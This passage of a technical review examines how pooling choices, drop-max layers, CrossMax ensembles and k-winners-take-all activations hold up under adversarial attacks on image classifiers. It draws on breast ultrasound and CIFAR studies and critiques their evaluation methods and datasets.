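Three more gradient attacks also left every network with an accuracy of 0% or 1%. These attacks increased the perturbation until the network's output changed, so the accuracies can't show whether the type of pooling makes a difference. As in Carlini and Wagner's test of the bounded ReLU, only the size of the perturbations could show that, and the study does not report it.

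Average pooling seems to improve accuracy against the transferred attack by seven to nine points, but that is only 14 to 18 of the 200 images. The Inception-ResNet's 52% accuracy is no better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, and always predicting "no finding" would have given 53.5% accuracy.

Under Gaussian noise, average pooling raised NASNet's accuracy by 18 points and lowered the Inception-ResNet's by the same amount. The theory predicts that the type of pooling has a consistent effect on noise, so both networks should have improved. With only one trained network of each kind, chance differences in training could easily be larger than the effect of the pooling.

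The local-search attack changes selected pixels instead of the whole image. It reduced NASNet's accuracy to 32% with max-pooling but failed on every image with average pooling. Drop-max might also do well against this kind of attack. But on the Inception-ResNet, average pooling was slightly worse than max-pooling. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues transferred the local-search images between the two designs, NASNet's accuracy was much lower with average pooling (38%) than with max-pooling (56%).

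Of the attacks tested, the single-pixel attack is closest to the case in Xian and colleagues' theorem, where one value is false. It failed on all 200 images, even in the networks with ordinary max-pooling. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues think this is because an attacker can change less in a grey pixel than in a coloured one.

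## What did the breast ultrasound study of drop-max show?

Sun and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have measured how a drop-max layer performs under attack. They added one to a ResNet-50 that classifies breast tumours on ultrasound as benign or malignant, and its F1 score under the CW attack rose from 0.467 to 0.740. The network also had adversarial training and unusual pretraining, so only comparisons that hold both constant can isolate the layer's effect.

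The 1,190 images (726 benign, 464 malignant) came from two public collections, BUSI and BUSIS. Sun and colleagues padded each image to a square before resizing it, so that the tumours kept their shape. They split the images into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Their scores are averages over the five rounds. All attacks had a perturbation budget of 5/255.

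For comparison, a network that labelled every tumour malignant would detect all 464 cancers, but only 39% of its labels would be correct, giving an F1 score of 0.56. No attack could lower that score, because the network's output would be the same for every image.

### Training on adversarial inputs

Robust self-training (RST) began as a way to use unlabelled images. A network learns from labelled images, labels the others itself, and then trains on both. Sun and colleagues used only labelled scans, so their version has no self-training left in it. It minimises the sum of two losses:

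$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\bar{x} \in D(x_i)} \ell\big(f(\bar{x}), y_i\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on unaltered scans. In the right-hand term, *D*(*x_i*) is a set of adversarial versions of scan *x_i*, and only the most damaging version contributes. This amounts to adversarial training that also uses the unaltered scans.

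The multi-instance version (MIRST) also trains on the steps between a scan and its most damaging version, to make a smooth boundary easier to learn from few images:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j\, \ell\big(f(\bar{x}_j), y_i\big)$$

Sun and colleagues set α to 1, ran PGD for ten steps on each training scan, and used four of the resulting images with weights β of 0.34, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.16. According to their formula, these are the images after the first four steps, and the least altered one has the largest weight.

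Suppose the loss is 0.3 on an unaltered scan, rises to 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 after the first four steps, and reaches 2.0 on the most damaging version. RST adds 0.3 and 2.0 to get 2.3. MIRST adds 0.3 to the weighted average of the four middle losses, 0.74, to get 1.04. MIRST is a gentler form of adversarial training, and its benefit was small. With ordinary pretraining, it scored about 0.02 higher than RST under each attack and 0.009 lower on unaltered scans.

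### Pretraining without labels

A network that has to learn from about a thousand scans usually trains on ImageNet photographs first. In ordinary pretraining, it learns to name the object in each photograph. SimCLR needs no names. It takes a batch of *N* photographs, makes an altered copy of each, and trains the network to recognise which images belong together. For an image *i* and its partner *j*, the loss is

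$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where *z* is the network's output for an image, sim is the cosine similarity between two outputs, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the two partners have similar outputs and the other 2(*N* − 1) images in the batch have different ones.

SimCLR raised MIRST's F1 score from 0.748 to 0.830 on unaltered scans, and slightly under PGD and CW. For RST, it raised the score under FGSM from 0.519 to 0.620, but lowered it under PGD from 0.496 to 0.425 and under CW from 0.482 to 0.467.

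Sun and colleagues tested drop-max only in networks with SimCLR pretraining, so the size of its apparent benefit depends on which network it is compared with. Under PGD attack, RST with drop-max scored 0.580. That is 0.155 better than the same network without the layer, but only 0.084 better than RST with ordinary pretraining and no drop-max.

### The layer's own share

The table gives the F1 scores on breast ultrasound for networks that differ only in the training method and the first pooling layer.

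| Attack | RST, max-pooling | RST, drop-max | MIRST, max-pooling | MIRST, drop-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| FGSM | 0.620 | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
| PGD | 0.425 | 0.580 | 0.544 | 0.586 |
| CW | 0.467 | 0.740 | 0.512 | 0.734 |

Sun and colleagues report these gains in relative terms. Their 58.51% improvement for RST under CW is a rise from 0.467 to 0.740, an absolute gain of 0.273. Their 7.65% improvement for MIRST under PGD is an absolute gain of 0.042.

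Drop-max and multi-instance training seem to have much the same effect. Under PGD, multi-instance training alone raised the RST score by 0.119, drop-max alone by 0.155, and the two together by 0.161. With drop-max, the RST and MIRST scores differed by at most 0.014 in any row.

Sun and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across the five rounds. With 464 cancers, a sensitivity of around 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.02 from sampling alone, and chance differences in training add to that. The gains under FGSM and the change on unaltered scans could easily be due to chance. The gain for RST under PGD and both gains under CW are too large for sampling error to explain.

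A network that labelled every scan malignant would score 0.56. Without drop-max, every PGD and CW score in the table is below that, and with drop-max the PGD scores are only just above it. The sensitivity of MIRST with drop-max fell from 79.9% on unaltered scans to 58.7% under PGD, so it would miss about 192 of the 464 cancers instead of about 93. Only the CW results with drop-max suggest that the network might still be useful under attack.

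### Why the CW result is odd

PGD took 20 steps of 0.001, just enough to reach the limit of 0.0196 on the change to each pixel. CW took only 10 steps of the same size. If it started from the unaltered scan, it could change a pixel by at most 0.01, about half the limit. If it started from a random point within the limit, the total change could still reach 0.0196.

With drop-max, the ten-step CW attack did less harm than the single-step FGSM attack, with RST scoring 0.740 under CW and 0.641 under FGSM. This is one of the warning signs of gradient masking, but the gap could instead have arisen because FGSM used the whole budget and CW may not have been able to in ten steps. However, the same CW attack did much more harm than FGSM to the networks without drop-max, where RST scored 0.467 under CW and 0.620 under FGSM, so the number of steps alone does not explain the gap.

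A comparison between CW and PGD makes the result stranger. In a network with only two classes, the two attacks should move in the same direction. Let *m* be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one. The gradients of the two losses are then

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{PGD}} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x m \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla_x L_{\text{CW}} = -\nabla_x m,$$

where *p_y* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The factor 1 − *p_y* is positive, and both attacks keep only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel moves the same way under either. (The exception is a network so confident that the factor rounds to zero.) Sun and colleagues describe their CW attack as similar to PGD except for the loss. If both attacks started from the same image, CW's ten steps were simply the first ten of PGD's twenty, and CW should not have done more harm than PGD.

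The results with drop-max fit this well, since RST falls from 0.825 on unaltered scans to 0.740 after ten steps and 0.580 after twenty. The results without the layer fit badly, because CW did slightly more harm than PGD to MIRST (0.512 against 0.544) and did nearly nine tenths of PGD's damage to RST in half the steps. With ordinary pretraining, CW also did slightly more harm than PGD to both networks. So the low CW scores without drop-max may be the puzzling ones, rather than the high scores with it.

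Gradient masking is still possible, because the second-largest value in a window can change position during an attack. But masking would probably have weakened PGD too, since PGD uses the same gradient, and the PGD scores with drop-max would then also be too high. PGD did more harm than FGSM in all four networks, though, as expected of a working attack. Some setting of the CW attack, such as its starting point, may also have differed between the runs with and without the layer. The published details are not enough to decide between these explanations.

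Sun and colleagues also tested a network without drop-max that they trained only on adversarial scans. It scored 0.489 on unaltered scans, 0.253 under FGSM, 0.096 under PGD and 0.479 under CW. The CW attack barely lowered its score, even though PGD fooled it very easily. A high CW score in this study is therefore weak evidence of robustness, whatever kind of pooling the network uses.

### Duplicate scans

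The BUSI collection has problems that became widely known only after the study appeared. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, compared all 780 images with one another and found that 155 were copies of others. Another 70 showed the armpit instead of the breast. Eight tumour images appeared in both the benign and the malignant folder, so no network could classify both copies correctly. Measurement marks remained on 127 images, and these can show a network where the tumour is.

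BUSI has 647 tumour images and 133 images of normal tissue. Pawłowska and colleagues counted 457 tumour images that remain after removing duplicates, images that show armpits or biopsy needles, and images with conflicting labels. *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification* kept the same number when it used BUSI as a test set.

*BUSIS* (2018) describes the other collection, which has 562 images, so the two together contain 1,209 images of tumours. Sun and colleagues used 19 fewer and do not explain why. Even if all 19 missing images were faulty ones from BUSI, 171 of the 190 faulty images would have remained.

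Duplicate images matter most when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. *Adaptive Bidirectional Task Interaction for Joint Segmentation and Classification of Breast Ultrasound* (Al Shafi, Zunayed and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in BUSI, using 1,000 random splits with 70% of the images for training and 15% for testing. On average, 32.5% of the test images had a duplicate in the training set. BUSI supplied just over half of the images in the drop-max study, so if that study divided its images into five parts at random, perhaps one test image in six had a copy in the training set.

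An adversarially trained network has already been trained on attacked versions of those scans with the correct labels, so its robust scores are probably too high. Both networks had this advantage, so it does not explain the difference between drop-max and max-pooling, but it could still distort the comparison if one of them was better at memorising scans.

### Tests since 2022

No independent team appears to have published a test of the drop-max layer. Dong and colleagues describe it in their survey but did not include it in their own experiments. Xian and colleagues present a theorem in favour of the second-largest value, but they cite only the ultrasound study as evidence that the layer works.

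The closest thing to a replication is a test of the training method, MIRST. Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, compared MIRST with several other methods on mammograms, using a VGG16 network. They do not mention a drop-max layer. They used two datasets, one of 4,346 images from a single institution and the other CMMD, a public Chinese collection of 5,202 images. Their method, ARFL, rewards the network for features that correlate strongly with the diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC on unaltered mammograms and under a seven-step PGD attack.

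| Training | Institution, unaltered | Institution, PGD | CMMD, unaltered | CMMD, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Half unaltered, half adversarial | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| MIRST | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Half and half, with ARFL | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |

The half-and-half method is close to what Sun and colleagues call RST. MIRST did better than RST under attack on one set of mammograms and worse on the other, so its small advantage on ultrasound did not hold consistently on mammograms.

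These figures are weak evidence about strong attacks, though. Hao and colleagues set the attack's budget to 0.0001 to keep the perturbations invisible. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 200 times smaller than the budget in the ultrasound study and a fortieth of one grey level in an ordinary image. MIRST even scored slightly higher under attack than without it.

### An experiment that could settle it

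The most obvious gap is that Sun and colleagues tested drop-max only in networks that also had adversarial training, either RST or MIRST. An undefended ResNet-50 with max-pooling scored zero under PGD and CW, so testing drop-max without adversarial training would show directly whether the layer protects a network.

They also had no average-pooling network for comparison. Dong and colleagues write that replacing max-pooling with average pooling significantly improves the robustness of medical networks. The chest X-ray results of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues support this for some attacks, but not for gradient-based white-box attacks. Still, if average pooling did as well as drop-max on ultrasound, there would be no reason to think that choosing the second-largest value has a particular benefit.

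All the attacks were white-box and gradient-based. The study included no black-box or adaptive attacks, did not use AutoAttack, and covered only the breast. The *BUSIS* images came from three Chinese hospitals that used scanners from four manufacturers, but the study reports only combined scores. It therefore doesn't show whether the benefit would hold on a scanner whose images were not used in training.

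A better experiment would train the same ResNet-50 with max-pooling, average pooling and drop-max, each with and without adversarial training. Every version would need the same pretraining and several training runs, so that readers could compare the layer's effect with random variation between runs.

The data would also need more careful handling. Al Shafi and colleagues show how to deal with the duplicates in BUSI. They grouped the images using the published list of copies, searched for others by comparing small thumbnails, and removed groups with conflicting labels. They then kept each remaining group entirely in the training, validation or test set. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* counts 780 patient identifiers in BUSI, one for each image, although the images come from 600 women, so splitting by patient identifier is not a safe substitute. The same benchmark includes BUS-BRA,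 a public collection with 1,875 tumour images, and BrEaST, which has 266. A team could train on BUS-BRA and test on BrEaST to see whether any benefit carries over to scans from a different source.

The team should first run PGD and CW from the same starting point for 10, 20, 100 and 1,000 steps, since this check takes the least work. If the two attacks agree at every number of steps, the odd CW scores came from the settings. If drop-max loses its advantage as the number of steps grows, the original attacks were too short. The team should also increase the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds on every scan, to confirm that the attack works.

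An adaptive attack on drop-max could use BPDA, replacing the layer with a weighted average of the few largest values in each window. The gradient would then no longer depend on which value was second at that step. The team could also build adversarial inputs on the max-pooling network and try them on the drop-max network. If those did more harm than a direct attack, gradient masking would be the likely reason. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, would provide another check because it doesn't use gradients. With only two classes, AutoAttack's gradient attacks would have to use the gap between the two logits as their loss.

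A scan should count as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under each of these attacks. If drop-max still beat both max-pooling and average pooling by more than the variation between training runs, the layer would have a real effect. If it beat only max-pooling, average pooling would be the simpler choice, since every standard software library already includes it.

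## What happens when the largest scores are discarded at the output?

A drop-max layer discards large values near the start of a network. CrossMax does something similar at the end, where it combines several sets of class scores into one answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) introduced CrossMax in *Ensemble everything everywhere* as part of a larger defence. They tested this defence on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. Other researchers have since run adaptive attacks against it, but not against the drop-max layer.

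*DropMax* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an unrelated method that randomly leaves wrong classes out of the softmax during training to make a classifier more accurate.

### Combining scores by rank

CrossMax needs several predictors, each of which gives one logit per class. They can be separate networks, or layers of a single network with a small classifier attached to each. The usual way to combine predictors is to average their scores, but an attacker can then raise one predictor's score for a wrong class so high that the class gets the highest average. Fort and Lakshminarayanan based CrossMax on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

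CrossMax has three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
3. For each class, return a lower-ranked score, such as the second-highest. The class with the highest returned score wins.

Suppose three layers score three classes, class 1 is correct, and an attacker has hijacked layer C.

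| Layer | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 0 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −3, −1 |
| B | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, 0 |
| C (hijacked) | 0, 9, 1 | −9, 0, −8 | −9, 0, −4 |

Averaging the original scores gives 3, 4 and 0.3, so class 2 wins. The second-highest scores after step 2 are 0, −3 and −1, so CrossMax picks class 1. Increasing the 9 to 900 would raise class 2's average to 301 but would not change the CrossMax result. But CrossMax would pick class 2 if the attacker hijacked layer B in the same way as layer C.

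Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the median score when the predictors are equally good networks. They use the third-highest score when the predictors are layers of one network, because the early layers are less accurate. They first tried the rule on ten ordinary ResNet18 networks fine-tuned on small photographs. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the median alone gave 4% robust accuracy, and CrossMax gave 22%. The median with only the first subtraction also gave 4%, and the median with only the second gave 0%.

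### How the second subtraction misleads an attack

In the worked example, class 1 would win without either subtraction, because the second-highest original scores are 4, 2 and 0. Ranking alone protects against a single extreme score, so it is unclear what the subtractions add.

Let *ẑ* be the scores after step 1. For each class *c*, steps 2 and 3 then amount to

$$Y_c = \hat{z}_c^{(k)} - \hat{z}_c^{(1)},$$

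where (1) marks the highest score that any predictor gives the class and (*k*) marks the *k*-th highest. The final score is therefore a gap between two predictors, and it can never be above zero. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted step 2 to reward a class for consistent support. A class does get the best possible score, 0, if at least *k* predictors rank it first. But a class also scores close to 0 if the predictors agree on how unlikely it is. In the example, class 3 finishes second with −1, although no layer ranks it first.

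The final score of class 1 is 5 − 5 or 4 − 4, which stays at zero whatever small change the attacker makes. The gradient of that score is therefore also zero, so it gives the attacker no direct way to lower the score of the correct class.

The score of class 3 is (0 − 5) − (0 − 4), with the first bracket from layer A and the second from layer B. One way to raise this score is to increase the 4, which is layer B's score for the correct class. An attack that follows the gradient towards class 3 therefore increases layer B's confidence in the correct class. As long as two layers still rank class 1 first, class 3 can at most tie at zero.

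The gradient for class 2 is more useful to the attacker because it pushes layer A or B towards the wrong class. But a cross-entropy attack weights each wrong class by its softmax probability, which here gives class 3 about seven times the weight of class 2. With a plain average, the gradient for any wrong class raises that class's score in all three layers.

The arithmetic shows that CrossMax can mask gradients even when the layers behind it are easy to fool. How much this matters in a real network depends on the attack.

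### The rest of the defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine CrossMax with a change to the input, loosely modelled on the small movements of the human eye. They shrink each 32 × 32 photograph to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarge the copies back to 32 × 32, and stack them with the original, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, about three and six times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

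Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet and combined the classifiers' predictions with CrossMax. They call the resulting model a self-ensemble. The strongest version applies CrossMax again to self-ensembles from three training runs.

They chose this design because attacks on one layer often leave others unaffected. When they altered photographs to fool the final layer, most earlier layers still predicted the original class, and only the last few changed their prediction. Attacks on early or middle layers were similarly local. But these attacks were designed to fool only their target layer, so they don't show that it is hard to fool many layers at once when an attacker tries to.

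The table shows accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which consists of two gradient attacks, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss.

| Version | CIFAR-10, headline | CIFAR-10, DLR attack | CIFAR-100, headline | CIFAR-100, DLR attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.44 | 21.88 | 25.00 | 13.28 |
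| Self-ensemble | 53.12 | 43.75 | 46.29 | 30.08 |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.88 | 68.75 | 48.16 | 37.32 |
| Three self-ensembles, light adversarial training | 78.13 | 72.65 | 51.28 | 43.04 |

The best leaderboard entries they list scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Going by the headline figures, the defence came close to the CIFAR-10 score without adversarial training and beat the CIFAR-100 score by more than five percentage points.

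The headline figures are higher than those for the DLR attack alone. This should not happen under AutoAttack's usual rule, which counts only photographs that survive every attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan do not explain the difference. They may have retested the final adversarial inputs with fresh noise, so that some photographs that had fooled the network once no longer did. Under the usual rule, only the version with adversarial training on CIFAR-100 would beat the leaderboard, and only by 0.4 points.

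The CIFAR-10 results in the table also come from just 128 photographs, so sampling error alone is about four points.

### Two arguments that the gradients were sound

Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking very unlikely. They took a self-ensemble that classified CIFAR-100 photographs and had received light adversarial training, and replaced the last step of CrossMax with a mean. They reasoned that if choosing a score by rank had masked the gradient, this change should have caused a critical loss of robustness.

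| Subtractions | Second-highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.88 | 40.62 |
| Step 1 only | 46.88 | 48.44 |
| Step 1, then step 2 | 57.81 | 39.06 |

Robust accuracy with both subtractions fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. The paper presents this as reassuring because much of the robustness remained, but a loss of almost 19 points is also consistent with partial masking.

The test was too noisy to show what discarding the largest scores does. With a mean, step 1 lowers every class score by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The networks that produced 40.62% and 48.44% are therefore the same classifier, and the eight-point difference must come from chance. All six percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test used only 64 photographs. Every version also kept the random noise, so any masking caused by the noise would have affected all of them.

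Fort and Lakshminarayanan also propose that a network is robust if attacks against it typically look meaningful to people. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce patterns that resemble noise. With much larger budgets than 8/255, attacks on this defence produced recognisable changes, such as an extra edge that divided a pear into two apples. But such pictures show only what one attack found, so they don't rule out a less recognisable perturbation that it missed.

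### The adaptive attack

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions both caused severe gradient masking. They then attacked the defence with standard adaptive techniques. The table gives their corrected results on 100 photographs from each set, at a budget of 8/255.

| Photographs | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
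|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | about 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | about 14% |

With 100 photographs, the figures in the last column could be off by six or seven points, which is small compared with the drop from AutoAttack.

Replacing CrossMax with a mean helped to expose the masking. The layers and their weights stay the same, but the gradient now reaches every layer and pushes none of them towards the right answer. If the layers were hard to fool together, a smoother way of combining their scores would give an attacker little help. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had made almost the same replacement, but used it to check whether robustness disappeared under the usual attack. An adaptive attack can instead use the replacement to craft images, much like BPDA, and then test them on the real defence.

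The random noise is a separate obstacle, which attackers usually deal with by averaging the gradient over many runs (EOT).

### A mistake in the attack

The first version of the critique wrongly reported accuracies near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to how the attack measured changes to the photograph. PGD limited the change correctly within each round, but the next round measured its change from the altered photograph instead of the original.

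A pixel at grey level 60 should never go above 68 with a budget of 8/255. In the faulty code it could reach 68 after one round, 76 after two and 220 after 20. Fort measured actual changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. One published example shows a perturbation of 83/255, which is easy to see.

Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack before a conference in December 2024. Jie Zhang, the critique's first author, and Florian Tramèr, its senior author, acknowledged it within days, Zhang by email and Tramèr in public. In February 2025 they published the corrected figures and kept their conclusion that the defence is not robust. The corrected version also added an evaluation by Christian Schlarmann and the designers of AutoAttack, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein.

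Before the correction appeared, Fort had run a correctly limited adaptive attack on CIFAR-100 and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20%. Fort's network used all 54 layers of the ResNet152 and was considerably stronger than the public demonstration version that Zhang and colleagues had attacked, so the two results are compatible. Fort's figure is an upper limit, like any robust accuracy, and the short note gives few details of the attack.

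Fort is right that the first critique overstated its case, and that more than 20% is far from zero. But the defence's claimed robustness on CIFAR-100 was about 48%, and the best leaderboard entry had 42.67%. Even if Fort's figure is roughly correct, the stronger network would have lost more than half of its claimed robustness and would no longer be competitive. Fort does not appear to have published a reply to the corrected figures.

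### Attacks that also change what people see

Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two altered photographs that had fooled the network within a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience gave the same wrong answers. Fort argues that some perturbations of this size do change the content of a photograph, and that standard tests wrongly assume they never do.

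Two chosen photographs can't show how often this happens. CIFAR photographs are tiny and often hard to identify, so it would help to know how the audience would have classified the originals, or versions altered to fool an ordinary network. Still, the idea is reasonable for photographs, where the right label is whatever people see.

It works less well for diagnosis. A biopsy determines whether a lump is malignant, and altering the scan does not change the lump. If an altered ultrasound image misled the radiologist as well as the network, the attack would be more dangerous, because nobody would notice the network's error.

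### An independent test

Some further evidence comes from a master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, in which Jabary (2025) tested the defence on CIFAR-10 using Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code. Training for some of the networks also included random noise, shuffled resolutions and a little adversarial training with FGSM.

Without these additions, PGD could reduce accuracy almost to zero when it targeted the final layer or middle layers, but attacks on the ensemble itself were mostly ineffective. This is strange, because the ensemble's scores decide the final answer, so an attack that uses them should be the most direct. Masking by CrossMax would explain the result, although Jabary does not clearly separate the accuracy of the whole ensemble from that of the attacked layers.

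With the three additions, accuracy under PGD fell only slightly. Jabary concludes that the design is promising but cannot replace adversarial training. This cautious conclusion is consistent with the corrected critique, which appeared a month later.

### What carries over to a drop-max layer

As with a drop-max layer, the value that CrossMax passes on can change during an attack, and a perturbation spread over the whole image can get around the protection against single extreme values.

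The collapse under adaptive attack is therefore a warning about drop-max, but it does not predict how far the ultrasound results would fall. A drop-max layer has no second subtraction, so its gradient never pushes one value the wrong way to close a gap with another. It also adds no noise, and both differences make severe masking less likely. The photograph experiments also can't separate the masking caused by CrossMax from that caused by the noise.

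The method of testing carries over more easily, since an attacker can use BPDA to replace either rank-based rule with an average.

Nobody appears to have tested CrossMax on medical images, and its output probabilities could be a problem in diagnosis. Suppose three layers favour "malignant" over "benign" by 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 points. Each layer alone would give a probability of malignancy of about 95%. If CrossMax takes the second-highest score for each class, malignant gets 0 and benign gets −0.1, which softmax converts to a 52% probability of malignancy. If the third layer were less certain and favoured "malignant" by only 0.5, the probability would rise to 92%. The diagnosis is the same in both cases, but a clinic that sends patients for biopsy above a set probability would need to recalibrate these numbers before using them.

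## Which other changes to activations have survived stronger attacks?

The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) keeps the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, whereas the drop-max layer and CrossMax discard the largest values. It was designed to break the network's gradient, and a stronger attack later reduced its robust accuracy to almost nothing. Some newer changes to activations have kept small gains under AutoAttack, but only in networks that also had adversarial training. The evidence for all of them comes from ordinary photographs, mostly CIFAR-10.

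### Breaking the gradient on purpose

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, define the activation for a layer with values *y* as

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j, & \text{if } y_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest values in the layer} \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With *k* = 2, a layer that holds 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 returns 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.9. If an attacker raises the 0.5 to 0.61, the layer returns 0, 0.61, 0 and 0.9. The attacker changed one value by 0.11, but two outputs changed by about 0.6 each. If the two middle values had been almost equal, a far smaller change would have had the same effect.

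In a convolutional network, Xiao and colleagues treat all the feature maps in a layer as one long list of values and keep a fixed share γ of them. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 64 maps, each 32 × 32, keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 values.

They start from earlier work which suggests that accurate networks always have adversarial inputs, so they try to make these inputs hard to find instead of removing them. Their main theorem covers a layer with *m* inputs, *l* outputs and random starting weights. Let β be the squared size of a change relative to the squared size of the input, ignoring any part of the change that only scales the input up or down. The change almost certainly alters the set of winners if *l* is at least of the order of

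$$\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}.$$

The wider the layer, the smaller the input change needed to produce a new set of winners. Each new set makes the output jump, which makes the loss surface jagged. Xiao and colleagues argue that training still works because a network has far more weights than inputs, so changing the weights causes jumps much less often than changing the pixels does.

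This argument is about how hard it is to find adversarial inputs with a gradient. The bounded ReLU was meant to limit how far a small change to the image can move the output, and this argument provides no such limit. If anything, the jumps make the output less stable.

Xiao and colleagues also expected BPDA to fail. They knew of no smooth function close enough to k-WTA to replace it, and they thought the errors of any replacement would build up from layer to layer.

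### Averaging over nearby points

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released k-WTA networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The claimed robust accuracy was 13.1% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training.

They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial inputs only by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct logit and the next highest one as they moved away from a photograph in a random direction. The gap stayed almost constant, jumped to a new level, and stayed constant again within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient gives the slope on one of these plateaus but no information about the jumps between them.

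A sawtooth shows why this misleads PGD. Suppose the loss falls with a slope of −1 as one pixel gets brighter, but jumps up by 0.02 after every 0.01 of brightening. An attacker trying to raise the loss follows the slope and darkens the pixel. But brightening it by 0.1 would have raised the loss by 0.1, because the slope lowers the loss by 0.1 and the ten jumps raise it by 0.2. The attacker can discover this by comparing the loss at points many teeth apart.

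In an image with thousands of pixel values, an attacker can make this comparison in many random directions δ at once. The usual estimate from *M* points, in pairs on opposite sides of the image, is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j,$$

where *L* is the loss and σ is the standard deviation of the perturbations. If the loss is higher on one side, the pair pushes the estimate towards that side. Individual jumps point in all sorts of directions and mostly cancel out, which leaves the overall trend.

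Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-WTA without using a smooth replacement for it. They took 100 steps with 20,000 points at each, or two million points for each photograph, and set σ equal to the budget. They describe estimating the gradient from finite differences, as above, but the formula they print averages gradients, which would leave out the jumps. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

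The original black-box test used adversarial inputs transferred from another network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% or lower accuracy under attack.

The 0.16% is the more damaging result, because adversarial training normally works. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found in *MeanSparse* (2024) that an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training keeps 47.77% accuracy at the same budget under the two self-adjusting PGD attacks from AutoAttack. k-WTA breaks the gradient that the training attack follows, so the network learns from poor adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in many combined defences.

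### Pruned, thresholded and quantised activations

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a layer's activations each time the network runs. Xiao and colleagues list it among the defences that fail because an attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Tramèr and colleagues mention that an earlier attack exploited another weakness: adversarial inputs made on a less heavily pruned version of the network also fool the more heavily pruned one.

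A quantised activation rounds its output to a few fixed levels, so 0.41 and 0.44 might both become 0.4. The slope between levels is zero, so a gradient attack makes no progress. Tramèr and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why this isn't real protection. Rounding an undefended network's logits very finely would remove the gradient but almost never change the diagnosis. An attacker could estimate the gradient from finite differences or remove the rounding. The thirteen defences they broke included EMPIR, which combines networks whose weights and activations have different numerical precision.

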